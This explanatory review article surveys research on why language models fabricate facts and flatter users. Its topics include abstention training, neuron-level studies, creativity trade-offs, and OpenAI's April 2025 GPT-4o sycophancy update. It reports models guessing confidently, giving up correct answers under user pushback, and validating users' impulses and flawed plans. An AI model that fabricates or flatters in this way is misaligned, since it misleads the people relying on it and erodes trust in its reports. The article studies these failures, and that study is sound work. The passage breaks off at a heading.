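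Entanglement is complete in this small model, so combining the matrices would stop it from inferring French as well as from inventing Java. Changing the data works better. Suppose the two-by-two example gains a third person, who lives in Paris and speaks no French (a row of [1, 0]). The nuclear norm is now smallest when x is about 0.31, so a single counterexample removes most of the inference. This is an improvement if the rule is false, but if the rule is true and the third person is a rare exception, the model is now too cautious about Raul.

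### The claim that generalization is hallucination

Wong (2025) makes a broader claim in *'Generalization is hallucination' through the lens of tensor completions*. Every possible three-word sentence can be represented as a cell in a cube, with one axis for each word position. (A tensor is a grid of this kind with any number of axes.) A trained model gives every cell a probability, but the training text constrains only the cells whose first two words it contains, so the other cells need not be zero. Wong calls a confident prediction in one of these unconstrained cells an artifact.

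In very small transformers trained on random triples, Wong counted the sentences absent from the data whose last word the model predicted with at least 95% probability. These artifacts outnumbered the training sentences by a factor of 5 to 20. Models with fewer parameters produced more of them, which fits the argument about nuclear norms, since a small model has room for fewer independent patterns. Even the larger models produced more than ten artifacts per training sentence.

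Some artifacts are welcome. After learning that mice like cheese, a model may complete the unseen beginning "mice eats" with "cheese", which is what a user who made a grammatical mistake would want. But similarly structured sentences about families might lead the model to conclude that Jack and John are siblings when they are father and son. Wong argues that the model cannot tell the two cases apart.

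That is true of a model trained only on these sentences. A large language model's training also includes a great deal of text about families, Paris and programming, which seems to help. All five models in the table learned the true rule better than the invented ones, probably because it agreed with what they had already learned.

Much of the slogan's appeal also comes from loose definitions. If "generalization" and "hallucination" both mean predictions outside the training set, they are the same by definition, and Wong concedes that the claim is then "vacuously true". But a hallucination is usually defined as also being false or unsupported. The two may still have a common origin, but extra information could separate them. Wong suggests adding training sentences that end in a special "unsupported" token, to mark some of the blank cells as off limits. This is untested, and Wong warns that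 it could suppress good generalizations too. Nobody can label all the blank cells, so the result would depend on which ones the developer chose.

### Reused and compressed paths

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Hallucinations Arise?*, studied when fabrications appear in training. They represented knowledge as a graph, with people or things as nodes and relations as links, and trained small transformers to write out a path from one node to another. Two kinds of error appeared at different stages of training.

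The first, path reuse, appears early in training. Each prompt listed links from a larger graph of ten nodes, and the model had to find a path using only those links. The models often used links that existed in the larger graph but not in the prompt. For example, if the prompt connects John to Kim and Kim to Scott, the model may connect John directly to Scott because it has memorized that link from other examples. Recalling links is the right thing to do when the prompt provides none, so this fault is a useful skill used in the wrong situation, and context gating is the natural remedy. Models trained on 20% of the roughly four million possible examples eventually learned to follow the prompt, but with 0.1% of the examples, more training didn't fix the error.

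Path compression appears late in training, in a task where the models had to recall paths from memory in graphs of 1,000 nodes. Their accuracy on paths held back from training first rose to nearly perfect and then declined, in one case from 0.97 to 0.85. In the graph the researchers examined most closely, the most common error was to jump to a node three links away. The models tended to skip nodes with few links and land on nodes with many. Dai and colleagues suggest that the models mistake nodes that often appear in the same path for direct neighbors.

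The models were most accurate on unseen paths before compression set in, which suggests that they could learn the graph without it. Further training could also repair much of the damage. Reinforcement learning that rewarded valid links raised accuracy by up to about 0.3. Fine-tuning on correct paths raised it by up to about 0.2, but sometimes made badly affected models worse. These were small models on artificial graphs, although a milder form of the pattern appeared when the researchers turned the paths into short stories about people.

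### The incentive to guess

Some fabrications don't extend a pattern. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. No rule connects people to their birthdays, so a model that has not seen the date can only guess it.

The paper shows that pretraining, the first stage of training on a large body of text, produces such guesses even if the text contains no errors. The argument compares writing true statements with the easier task of telling true statements from false ones. For a model fresh from pretraining (a base model),

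error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The misclassification rate is how often the model's probabilities fail to separate valid statements from errors in an equal mix of the two. V is the set of valid statements and E is the set of plausible errors. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny because each person has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from actual frequencies, and pretraining keeps it small. For facts without a pattern, the bound is roughly the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

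Some researchers conclude that fabrication is inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarizes a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will fabricate on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program with a database of answers and a calculator would never fabricate if it responded "I don't know" to everything else. That is correct, but the program would not generalize. Kalai and colleagues also cite theoretical work showing that, for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce some valid ones. Avoiding fabrication therefore means losing some valid answers, but the theory doesn't establish how many any particular model would lose.

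After pretraining, developers could teach models to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of an answer can expect 0.1 points for guessing and nothing for abstaining, so guessing always pays. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering with confidence p is then

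p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, and a model should stay silent unless it is more than 90% sure.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about the same research, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older model would rank higher on an accuracy leaderboard, despite making almost three times as many errors. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show the effect of abstaining alone.

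### A gate that responds to familiar names

If the fault lies in answering, a model needs an internal signal of what it doesn't know. Claude's default refusal to answer questions about unknown names depends on one, and *Do I Know This Entity?* provides evidence of a similar signal in Google's Gemma 2 2B. Strengthening a direction for unknown entities made the model refuse almost every question about players, films, cities and songs. Removing the direction from the weights made it refuse much less often when it didn't know the answer. The researchers found the direction in the base model, before chat training, which suggests that chat training repurposed an existing recognition mechanism. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

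Anthropic's research series, Transformer Circuits Thread, reports that when Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to name a sport for the unknown Michael Batkin, features related to sports still pushed it toward naming one, but a parallel set of "can't answer" features outweighed them. When the researchers presented the same material as plain text to complete rather than as a conversation, the model wrote that Batkin plays pickleball. The model was therefore generating a plausible guess in both cases, and the "can't answer" features determined whether it gave that guess. Such features can also block answers the model knows. An August 2025 update in the series reports that "I don't know" features become more active when the model plays a child, even though it knows the answer.

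This is good evidence that the decision to answer is partly separable from the ability to generalize. In Gemma, however, the direction for unknown entities also weakens the attention heads that fetch facts about an entity, so it interferes with recall as well as with the decision to answer. In Claude, the researchers had to change features far beyond their normal strength to get an effect, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse a question about Michael Jordan. The circuit they found is probably only part of the mechanism.

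The gate's tendency to fail on familiar names also matters here. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them eventually produced a refusal. Similarly, once a model has learned where Raul lives, his name is familiar, but the model still has no information about how he programs, so the gate might well let the Java answer through. The experiment by Huang and colleagues couldn't show whether this happens, because "I don't know" was not among the ten answers they ranked.

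### Training a model to abstain

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained two Qwen3 models to fabricate less and measured ten other abilities before and after. During training, another model compared each response with web pages on the subject. The response earned a reward r of 1 if nothing in it contradicted the pages, and 0 if anything did. Training then maximized the average of

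r − β · D(new model, original model),

where D measures how far the new model's behavior has moved from the original's and β sets the penalty for moving. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns as much as a correct answer. The penalty keeps the model from simply abstaining every time, because the smallest change that earns the reward is to keep the correct answers and replace the wrong ones. When the penalty was too weak, the model wrote very short, uninformative responses.

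The table shows results for the larger model, which has 8 billion parameters. PopQA and GPQA (a set of difficult science questions) each appear in two forms, one that let the model abstain and one that required an answer.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False claims in long answers | 61.9% | 37.5% |
| Wrong answers on PopQA, abstention allowed | 71.2% | 26.8% |
| Wrong answers on GPQA, abstention allowed | 50.0% | 28.3% |
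| Correct answers on PopQA, answer required | 20.2% | 20.6% |
| Correct answers on GPQA, answer required | 48.2% | 48.8% |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 87.2 | 85.2 |
| Quality of open-ended answers (AlpacaEval) | 54.7 | 53.9 |
| Varied reasoning tasks (BBH) | 62.4 | 66.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 92.8 | 93.4 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 83.5 | 86.1 |
| Average of all ten ability tests | 61.6 | 62.2 |

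The scores with an answer required are the most informative because they show that the model knew as much as before and could still make an educated guess when asked to. Training therefore changed the model's disposition without removing the capability. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 to 8.6). The smaller model's average ability score fell slightly, from 58.7 to 58.2.

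How well the model kept its useful skills depended on the reward. When the researchers rewarded the share of claims that were verified, instead of requiring the whole response to be free of errors, the rate of false claims in long answers fell almost as far, to 40.6%. But the score for open-ended answers dropped from 54.7 to 42.2, because the model learned to write vague truisms and irrelevant facts.

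The result should be discounted a little. The researchers stopped training if any ability score fell by more than 10%, so they partly selected for models that kept their skills. Mathematics and programming also overlap little with factual questions and were never much at risk. None of the tests checked whether the model would still volunteer a sound inference about someone like Raul, or write good fiction, which may also involve neurons associated with hallucination. The fault was also far from gone, since the trained model was still wrong on about 60% of the PopQA questions it chose to answer.

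Abstention also withholds some correct answers. After training, the model declined 55.2% of the PopQA questions and 27.5% of the GPQA questions. Going by the published percentages, it gave about 44 fewer wrong answers and 2 fewer right ones per 100 questions on PopQA, and about 22 fewer wrong answers and 5 fewer right ones per 100 on GPQA. A larger share of the answers it withheld on GPQA would therefore have been correct.

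Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer earns one point, the trained model scores higher than the original on PopQA when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.05 points, and on GPQA when it is more than about 0.2. Most uses of a chatbot would probably meet both conditions. Under the usual grading, which doesn't penalize wrong answers, the trained model scores lower than the original on both tests.

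## Fabrication, creative writing and the tendency to comply

Training a model to abstain changes when it invents answers, but doesn't show which parts of the network produce them. One proposal is that the parts that write fiction also produce false facts, since a good story depends on plausible details that no source supports. Another is that fabrication comes from a general tendency to comply, so the model gives an answer because the user asked for one. If either is right, removing fabrication could also damage the model's ability to write fiction or its willingness to do what users ask.

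### Components that support creative writing

Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, looked for shared parts in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They treated each attention head and each quarter of an MLP as a component, which gives roughly a thousand components per model. They then switched off one component at a time by mean ablation. Component c normally adds a vector a_c(x) to the residual stream, and this vector depends on the text x. The researchers replaced it with its average over a reference set of texts,

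ā_c = E[a_c(x′)],

so that the component still added its typical contribution but no longer responded to the text at hand.

The researchers ablated each component in turn and had the model write stories for two benchmarks. In the first, the model is given three words, such as "petrol", "diesel" and "pump", and must write a story of at most five sentences that avoids the obvious plot. A "surprise" score measures how far the meaning shifts from one sentence to the next. In the second, CS4, the model revises a story to meet between 7 and 39 constraints, and GPT-4 grades the creativity of the result. The researchers ranked the components by how much ablating them reduced creativity on each benchmark, averaged the two ranks and kept the top ten.

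They then ablated these ten, again one at a time, while the model answered 2,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. As a control, they ablated 200 randomly chosen components. Several of the ten ablations raised accuracy on both question sets, well beyond the typical effect of ablating a random component. General damage doesn't explain the gain, because the models still predicted ordinary text almost as well as before (perplexity rose from 6.50 to 6.51 in Qwen and from 6.40 to 6.41 in Llama). The answers also stayed about the same length.

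Glazer and colleagues show results only for the components that beat the control. They give examples of corrected answers from four of ten components in Llama and five of ten in Qwen, which would be hard to attribute to chance. But about half of the components that matter most for creative writing seem to have no clear effect on factual accuracy. They did not run the reverse search, which would find the components whose loss most improves accuracy and then measure creativity. That would have been closer to what a developer trying to remove fabrication would do.

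Accuracy on short questions is also an imprecise measure of fabrication. Asked which country hosted the 2006 football World Cup, Qwen answered Italy before one component was ablated and Germany, the correct answer, afterward. The model must have stored the right answer, and the component somehow kept the model from giving it. This is a different fault from inventing a birthday the model never learned. Some other corrections concern only the form of the answer. Asked in which decade the New Model Army was created, Qwen answered "1645" before the ablation and "1640s" after it. This counts as a corrected error in the scoring, although "1645" was not a fabrication.

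### Steering toward and away from creativity

In a second experiment, Glazer and colleagues had each model write 50 stories from prompts that asked for originality and 50 from plain prompts with the same cue words. They averaged the activations over each set and subtracted one average from the other to get a creativity direction v. While the model wrote, they added αv to the residual stream in one middle layer. A positive α steers toward creativity and a negative α away from it. The table shows accuracy on TriviaQA and the surprise score for stories.

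| α | Llama accuracy | Llama surprise | Qwen accuracy | Qwen surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 54.2% | 0.039 | 50.0% | 0.058 |
| −1 | 51.1% | 0.047 | 49.5% | 0.072 |
| 0 | 50.2% | 0.051 | 45.0% | 0.079 |
| +1 | 46.2% | 0.053 | 37.5% | 0.078 |
| +2 | 44.0% | 0.057 | 33.8% | 0.083 |

The gains under negative steering are the most informative part of the table, because arbitrary interference would probably lower accuracy whether the steering was positive or negative. In Qwen, steering at −1 raised accuracy by 4.5 points and reduced surprise by 9%. Doubling the strength added only another half a point of accuracy, while the loss of surprise grew to 27%. So even where two behaviors share a direction, a developer may be able to get most of the benefit of removing one with only a modest loss of the other. Llama did not show this favorable tradeoff, since steering at −2 raised accuracy by 4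 points and reduced its surprise score by 24%.

The researchers also built a hallucination direction by subtracting the average activations for correct TriviaQA answers from those for wrong ones. Its cosine similarity with the creativity direction was 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama. For comparison, they computed a direction for positive versus negative film reviews, which should be unrelated to both. In Llama it nearly was, with cosines of −0.07 with creativity and −0.13 with hallucination, but in Qwen the cosines were −0.46 and −0.39. Directions built this way can apparently align quite strongly for reasons that have little to do with their labels, so the 0.74 in Qwen is weaker evidence of a link between creativity and hallucination than the 0.69 in Llama.

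The meaning of the creativity direction is also uncertain. The prompts for original stories ruled out the most obvious use of the words (such as filling up at a petrol station), but the plain prompts did not. The direction may therefore partly represent avoiding the most obvious idea. In a trivia quiz, the most obvious answer is often right, so a model steered this way would make more mistakes. This would still be shared machinery, but much narrower than creativity.

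Steering toward factual accuracy also had a downside. It lowered both models' scores on two tests of divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas. In one test, the model lists unusual uses for everyday objects. In the other, it lists words that are as unrelated to each other as possible. The only large drop was Qwen's score on the unrelated words test, which fell from 68.1 to 60.7. The other three scores fell by 5% or less.

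Glazer and colleagues call the trade-off a "structural" feature of current models, but their experiments on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters can't establish that. They also suggest ways around the trade-off, such as routing creative and factual requests differently. This would be a form of context gating, and it would suit fabrication and creative writing well, since a request for a story is usually easy to tell from a request for a fact.

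### Other ways of reducing hallucination

If fabrication and creativity were inseparable, every method that reduces one should reduce the other. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, applied three published methods to Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters:

- In Chain of Verification, the model drafts an answer, writes questions that would check it, answers them and then revises the draft.
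- Decoding by Contrasting Layers (DoLa) subtracts the predictions of an early layer from those of the last one, which favors words that the later layers contribute.
- Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt.

The researchers measured divergent creativity (novelty and variety) separately from convergent creativity (solving the problem within its constraints). On CS4, one of the two benchmarks, they scored the variety of phrases in the stories. The other, NeoCoder, sets programming problems that forbid up to five techniques, and its divergent score is the share of techniques in a solution that no human solution in the dataset used. The table gives the change in divergent creativity relative to the same model without the method.

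| Method | Programming | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | Up to +12.5% in Llama 1B; +2% to +4% in Llama 8B and Qwen-Coder 7B; −3% to +2% in Mistral 7B | +5% to +8% in Llama 1B and 8B; about +2% in Mistral 7B |
| DoLa | Mostly −2.5% to −0.5% | About −8% in Llama 1B; −3% to −2% in Llama 8B and Mistral 7B |
| RAG | −5% to +3%, with no consistent direction | Not tested |

Convergent creativity hardly changed under any of the methods. DoLa's losses were also small compared with the drop in surprise that Glazer and colleagues produced with strong steering.

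Banerjee and colleagues did not measure how far hallucination fell in these experiments, so their results don't show how much creativity is lost for a given reduction in hallucination. A method that did little to reduce fabrication would also do little harm to creativity. Varied phrasing is also a different quality from a surprising plot. Still, it makes sense that DoLa was the only one of the three methods to consistently reduce divergent creativity, since it was the only one that changed how the model turns its internal states into words. Chain of Verification and RAG give the model more text to work with and don't change the network. Developers can perhaps avoid much of the loss in creativity by checking the model's drafts instead of changing how the model generates them.

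The two studies found that machinery in different places. Banerjee and colleagues trained probes to predict creative solutions to programming problems and found the strongest correlations in early layers, which may be why subtracting an early layer hurts. In the other study, the components whose ablation corrected answers were all in layers 10 to 17, around the middle of the network. This may be because writing unusual code and writing surprising stories depend on different parts of the network.

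### Neurons that predict fabrication

The evidence on compliance comes from single neurons. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for neurons that are more active when a model makes up an answer. They asked each model TriviaQA questions ten times each, then kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without admitting ignorance. This removed questions that the model answered inconsistently.

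For every neuron j and token t, they computed a contribution score,

CETT = ‖h_j,t‖ / ‖h_t‖,

where h_t is the vector that the whole MLP layer adds to the residual stream and h_j,t is the part of it that comes from neuron j. They averaged the scores over the words that contained the answer and, separately, over the rest of the response. A classifier then learned to pick out the answer words of wrong responses from everything else. Including the other words as negative examples kept it from choosing neurons that are active throughout a response.

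The classifier was a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a fabrication as σ(θ · x), where x lists the contribution scores and θ gives each neuron a weight. Training minimized the prediction error plus a penalty,

λ Σ |θ_j|,

which pushes most of the weights to exactly zero. The neurons left with positive weights are the H-Neurons. They made up between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons, well under 0.1%.

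These few neurons predicted errors fairly well. In Gemma 3 27B, the classifier distinguished right from wrong TriviaQA answers with 83.6% accuracy, compared with 65.2% for a classifier using the same number of random neurons. It did even better on questions about things that don't exist, such as who makes the medicine "volor pri octacap" (95.9%, compared with 58.2%). But in Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on questions about invented things was only 43.1%. The neurons also predicted errors in the base models, and chat training changed them less than other neurons in most of the models. This fits the theory that fabrication begins in pretraining.

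To find out what the neurons do, the researchers multiplied their activations by a factor between 0 (switched off) and 3 (tripled) and tested four kinds of over-compliance:

- accepting a false premise, for example by describing the feathers of cats
- adopting a false claim from a text in the prompt
- giving up a correct answer after the user says "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"
- following harmful instructions that come with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safety training

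Compliance generally rose with the factor on all four. The average slope was about 3.0 percentage points per unit in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the larger ones. The rise was uneven, and in the smallest model the rate of giving up correct answers rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons represent a general tendency to put compliance before accuracy, and that fabrication is one result.

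If they are right, removing the neurons could also harm a useful skill. In the test with false texts, a model counts as over-compliant when it answers from the text in the prompt instead of from memory. Users often want it to do that, for instance when a document is newer than the model's training data or when they are asking about a novel. A model that scores lower for over-compliance may therefore have become worse at using documents. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that simply suppressing the neurons is not enough, because a remedy also has to keep the model helpful.

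The causal claim also has a gap, because the researchers compared H-Neurons with random neurons for prediction but report no such comparison for scaling activations. Tripling the activations of other neurons might also make a model more gullible.

### Attempts to control fabrication through the neurons

Two follow-up studies included that control, but they measured factual errors instead of compliance. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, repeated the search in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and six domains, including law, finance and computer code. They then scaled the neurons by factors from 0 to 3 in three of the models. Switching the neurons off changed the rate of wrong answers by 0.19 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.316). Scaling them by 3 made no significant difference either.

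The neurons also differed between domains. The researchers measured prediction by AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one (0.5 is chance). It averaged 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 when a classifier trained on one domain was tested on another. But the study counts any wrong answer as a hallucination, and some of its tasks were to judge the tone of financial news or spot security flaws in code. Errors on those tasks are misjudgments, not fabrications in the usual sense, so it is not surprising that they involve other neurons.

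Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested only factual questions and found better transfer. A classifier trained on general trivia in Gemma 3 4B reached an AUROC of 0.868 on biomedical questions. But the individual neurons were not special, since 19 of the 22 that the method selected across three datasets had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron it had not selected. Repeating the selection on resampled data gave sets that overlapped by only 0.45 to 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, and no neuron appeared in the sets for all three datasets. The penalty in the regression explains much of this. When two neurons carry the same information, the penalty is the same whether the weight is split between them or given to one, so chance variation in the data determines which is selected.

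In the same study, Cavus and colleagues conclude that the neurons exert causal control as a group, but the evidence is weak. Switching off nine of them in Gemma lowered accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, and switching off seven in MedGemma, a medical version of the model, lowered accuracy on biomedical questions from 48.6% to 47.7%. Both changes were statistically significant. However, switching off random neurons in the same layers also lowered Gemma's accuracy, to 48.2%, and raised MedGemma's to 50.4%, a shift twice as large as the one from the selected neurons. Switching off the selected neurons also made answers less accurate, whereas removing a cause of fabrication should make them more accurate. One reason may be that the researchers kept every neuron with a nonzero weight, which could include neurons that are more active in correct answers.

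These results don't refute the link with compliance. Cavus and colleagues counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer, and Vaddi and Vaddi checked whether responses matched the correct answer. If switching off the neurons made a model less likely to guess, neither study's scoring would have shown the improvement, and the first study's would have counted any correct guesses the model withheld as losses. Switching off a neuron can't supply a fact the model never learned, so abstention is the best result one could expect on such questions. Nobody has yet combined the scaling experiment with a random control and a test that gives credit for abstaining.

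A small set of neurons can predict errors on factual questions, at least within related subjects, but many other sets would probably do about as well. The claim that these neurons drive over-compliance rests on one study that lacked the necessary control. There is no good evidence that suppressing them reduces fabrication.

### Why a good predictor can be a poor place to intervene

A neuron can predict fabrication without contributing to it. For example, a neuron that responds to obscure names would be active before many wrong answers, because models have less information about obscure people. Switching the neuron off would not supply the missing information.

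Even a neuron that does contribute may be one of very many. Suppose that 1,000 neurons all carry the same signal s, each with some noise of its own,

x_j = s + e_j,

and that later layers respond to the sum. Averaging 25 of these neurons cuts the noise to a fifth, which may be enough for an accurate classifier. But switching off the same 25 removes only 2.5% of the signal that reaches the later layers. A few neurons are enough to read the signal, and a large share of them would have to change to control it.

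In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in four models answering medical questions. A classifier on a single layer predicted wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.86. Carefully chosen neurons predicted clearly better than random ones only in sets of fewer than about 50. With about 300 of a layer's more than 11,000 neurons, a random set did just as well. Steering the models through the most predictive neurons changed the output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons, and the difference could be zero (95% confidence interval −0.0002 to 0.0096). Stronger steering did not make the answers more accurate. The experiment covered only one layer at a time, and some of the 16 combinations of model and dataset had too few wrong answers for a reliable test.

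The one partial success comes from *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026), which asked Qwen2.5-32B for academic references and searched for neurons that predicted errors in each part of a reference. Switching off the 224 neurons that predicted title errors raised the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 82.8%, and switching off the 78 for authors raised the share of correct author lists from 17.5% to 23.7%. Switching off random neurons made every part less accurate. Each condition covered only about 100 references, so the gain in titles is six or seven references. The same treatment lowered accuracy slightly for years and by 6 points for venues. Across all five parts, the advantage over switching off random neurons fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.062).

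The same paper reports much larger effects from amplification. Multiplying the title neurons by four cut correct titles to 4.7%, but it also cut correct author lists to zero and correct DOIs (the identifiers of published papers) from 54.6% to 2.4%. This looks more like general damage than specific control over false titles, and the researchers did not amplify random neurons for comparison.

Choosing components by their effects avoids much of this problem. Glazer and colleagues ranked components by how removing each one changed the stories, without testing whether its activity predicted anything. Their components were also much larger than a handful of neurons. These two differences may explain why ablating a single component could improve factual accuracy in their experiments, while switching off the best predictors of error did not.

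## Flattery and helpfulness

Sycophancy resembles helpfulness because both involve noticing what a user wants and responding to it. Gao and colleagues tied certain neurons to over-compliance, a hint that the two may also share machinery. A developer who wants to remove sycophancy has to decide which parts of a pleasant, cooperative reply should go.

### The parts of a helpful reply

Suppose a user wants to leave their job and open a coffee cart. They have worked on the plan for a year and are excited about it, and they ask a chatbot what it thinks. The plan assumes sales of 60 cups a day, 26 days a month, at a profit of $2.50 per cup before rent. That comes to $3,900 a month, but rent is $5,000, so the cart would lose $1,100 a month.

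A reply can show understanding of what the user hopes for and would be giving up. It can be warm, through its tone and its respect for a year's work. It can offer practical help, such as calculating that the cart needs to sell 77 cups a day to break even and suggesting a cheaper location. It can also endorse the plan or decline to.

Now suppose that the user has good evidence that they would sell 100 cups a day, which would make a profit of $1,500 a month. The details of the advice would change, but the user should get as much understanding, warmth and practical help as before. Only the endorsement should depend on whether the plan is good. If E is the strength of the endorsement, what matters is the gap

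E(good plan) − E(weak plan).

A sycophantic model praises both plans, so its gap is close to zero. A model that criticizes every plan also has a gap close to zero, but it would get a perfect score on a sycophancy test that used only weak plans.

### How training on preferences rewards agreement

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its chat models. After pretraining, OpenAI fine-tunes the model on examples of good responses. The model then writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI scores them using a set of reward signals, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The signals measure whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

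Human preferences often enter through a reward model, a separate network that learns from people's choices between pairs of replies. In the standard version, the probability that someone prefers reply A to reply B is

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where r is the reward and σ is again the S-shaped curve. The reward model learns whatever explains the choices, including preferences that the raters didn't intend to express.

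For example, suppose raters give a correct answer 1 point if they can tell it is correct, and give agreement with the user 0.2 points. When the user is right, a correct answer also agrees with them, so there is no conflict. When the user is wrong, agreeing earns 0.2 points, while correcting them earns 1 point only from raters who recognize the error. Agreeing therefore earns more on average if fewer than 20% of raters recognize the error. With these invented numbers, a mild preference for agreement is enough to teach a model sycophancy on subjects that raters know little about.

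In this account, the same training incentive encourages both helpfulness and sycophancy, so the natural remedy is to use better-informed raters or change the balance of rewards.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI changed that balance by accident in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

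OpenAI's usual evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and went ahead. It finished the rollout on April 25, changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on April 28. It has since promised to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

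This fits the incentive account well, although OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment and describes no experiment that isolates the new signal. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, adds that desirable qualities such as trying to be useful or supportive can have unintended side effects.

### Where support becomes sycophancy

If supportiveness can turn into sycophancy, a developer needs to know where the line is. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, call sycophancy a "boundary failure" between social alignment (being polite, empathic and supportive) and epistemic integrity (staying grounded in evidence and correcting users when necessary). They count a response as sycophantic only if it meets three conditions:

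- The user expresses a belief, preference, assumption or view of themselves.
- The response shifts toward it. A friendly tone alone is not a shift.
- The shift makes the response less sound, for example by leaving a premise unexamined or a correction unmade.

The user with the coffee cart plan is confident that it will succeed, which meets the first condition. A chatbot could meet the other two by agreeing that the cart will make money, by giving detailed advice on choosing a van without mentioning the rent, or by praising the user's courage in a way that sounds like approval of the plan. It could also point out the loss, then retract the warning when the user objects without offering a new argument.

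By this definition, warmth alone is never sycophantic. But the same words can be good support in one conversation and sycophancy in another, so Li and colleagues argue that better detectors won't help until developers specify the boundary between the two. They have tested their rule on only 48 examples, and it classifies responses without explaining what produces them.

Motive can't settle the question either. In *Alignment Without Understanding*, Du, Lyu and colleagues (2025) review research on human communication that distinguishes empathy, which aims to understand someone, from flattery, which aims to gain something from them. They point out that AI systems have no such self-interest and flatter because their training data and objectives favor agreement. A better test for a model is whether its endorsement changes with the facts.

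### What people perceive as sycophantic

Personal questions often have no correct answer to compare a reply with, so *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) introduces a questionnaire about the chatbot's behavior. Across three studies, 877 people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot. The first study started with 30 statements, the second reduced them to eight, and the third confirmed the result with new participants and conversations. The eight statements form three groups, or facets: Uncritical Agreement (such as supporting the user's viewpoint), Obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery) and Excitement (such as enthusiasm about the conversation).

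In the second and third studies, the researchers instructed some chatbots to agree with and flatter the user and others to challenge the user. The table shows average ratings from the second study on a scale from 1 to 5, followed by each facet's correlation with other impressions of the chatbot in both studies.

| Facet | Flattering chatbot | Challenging chatbot | Empathy | Trust | Intention to use |
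|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical Agreement | 4.46 | 2.70 | 0.34, 0.34 | −0.01, 0.02 | 0.01, 0.07 |
| Obsequiousness | 3.82 | 2.17 | 0.09, −0.06 | −0.26, −0.34 | −0.18, −0.23 |
| Excitement | 3.93 | 3.51 | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.29, 0.32 |

People liked chatbots that seemed excited and disliked obsequious ones. They also found chatbots that agreed uncritically somewhat more empathic. Rehani and colleagues suggest that the warmth people want from AI may make it sycophantic.

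The correlations are too weak to establish that. A correlation of 0.34 means that differences in Uncritical Agreement account for only about 12% of the variation in perceived empathy. The chatbots either agreed or challenged, and none was instructed to disagree warmly, so the study did not test whether a chatbot can seem empathetic without agreeing uncritically. The participants also judged other people's conversations, and flattery may be harder to notice when one is receiving it.

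In the fourth study, three language models rated all 838 conversations in the pool. Their ratings also distinguished the flattering chatbots from the challenging ones, but the difference in Excitement was about two points, compared with 0.4 in people's ratings. Automated judges may therefore confuse enthusiasm with flattery more than people do. A developer who used one to train sycophancy out of a model could easily remove the enthusiasm that users like.

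### Training models to be warm

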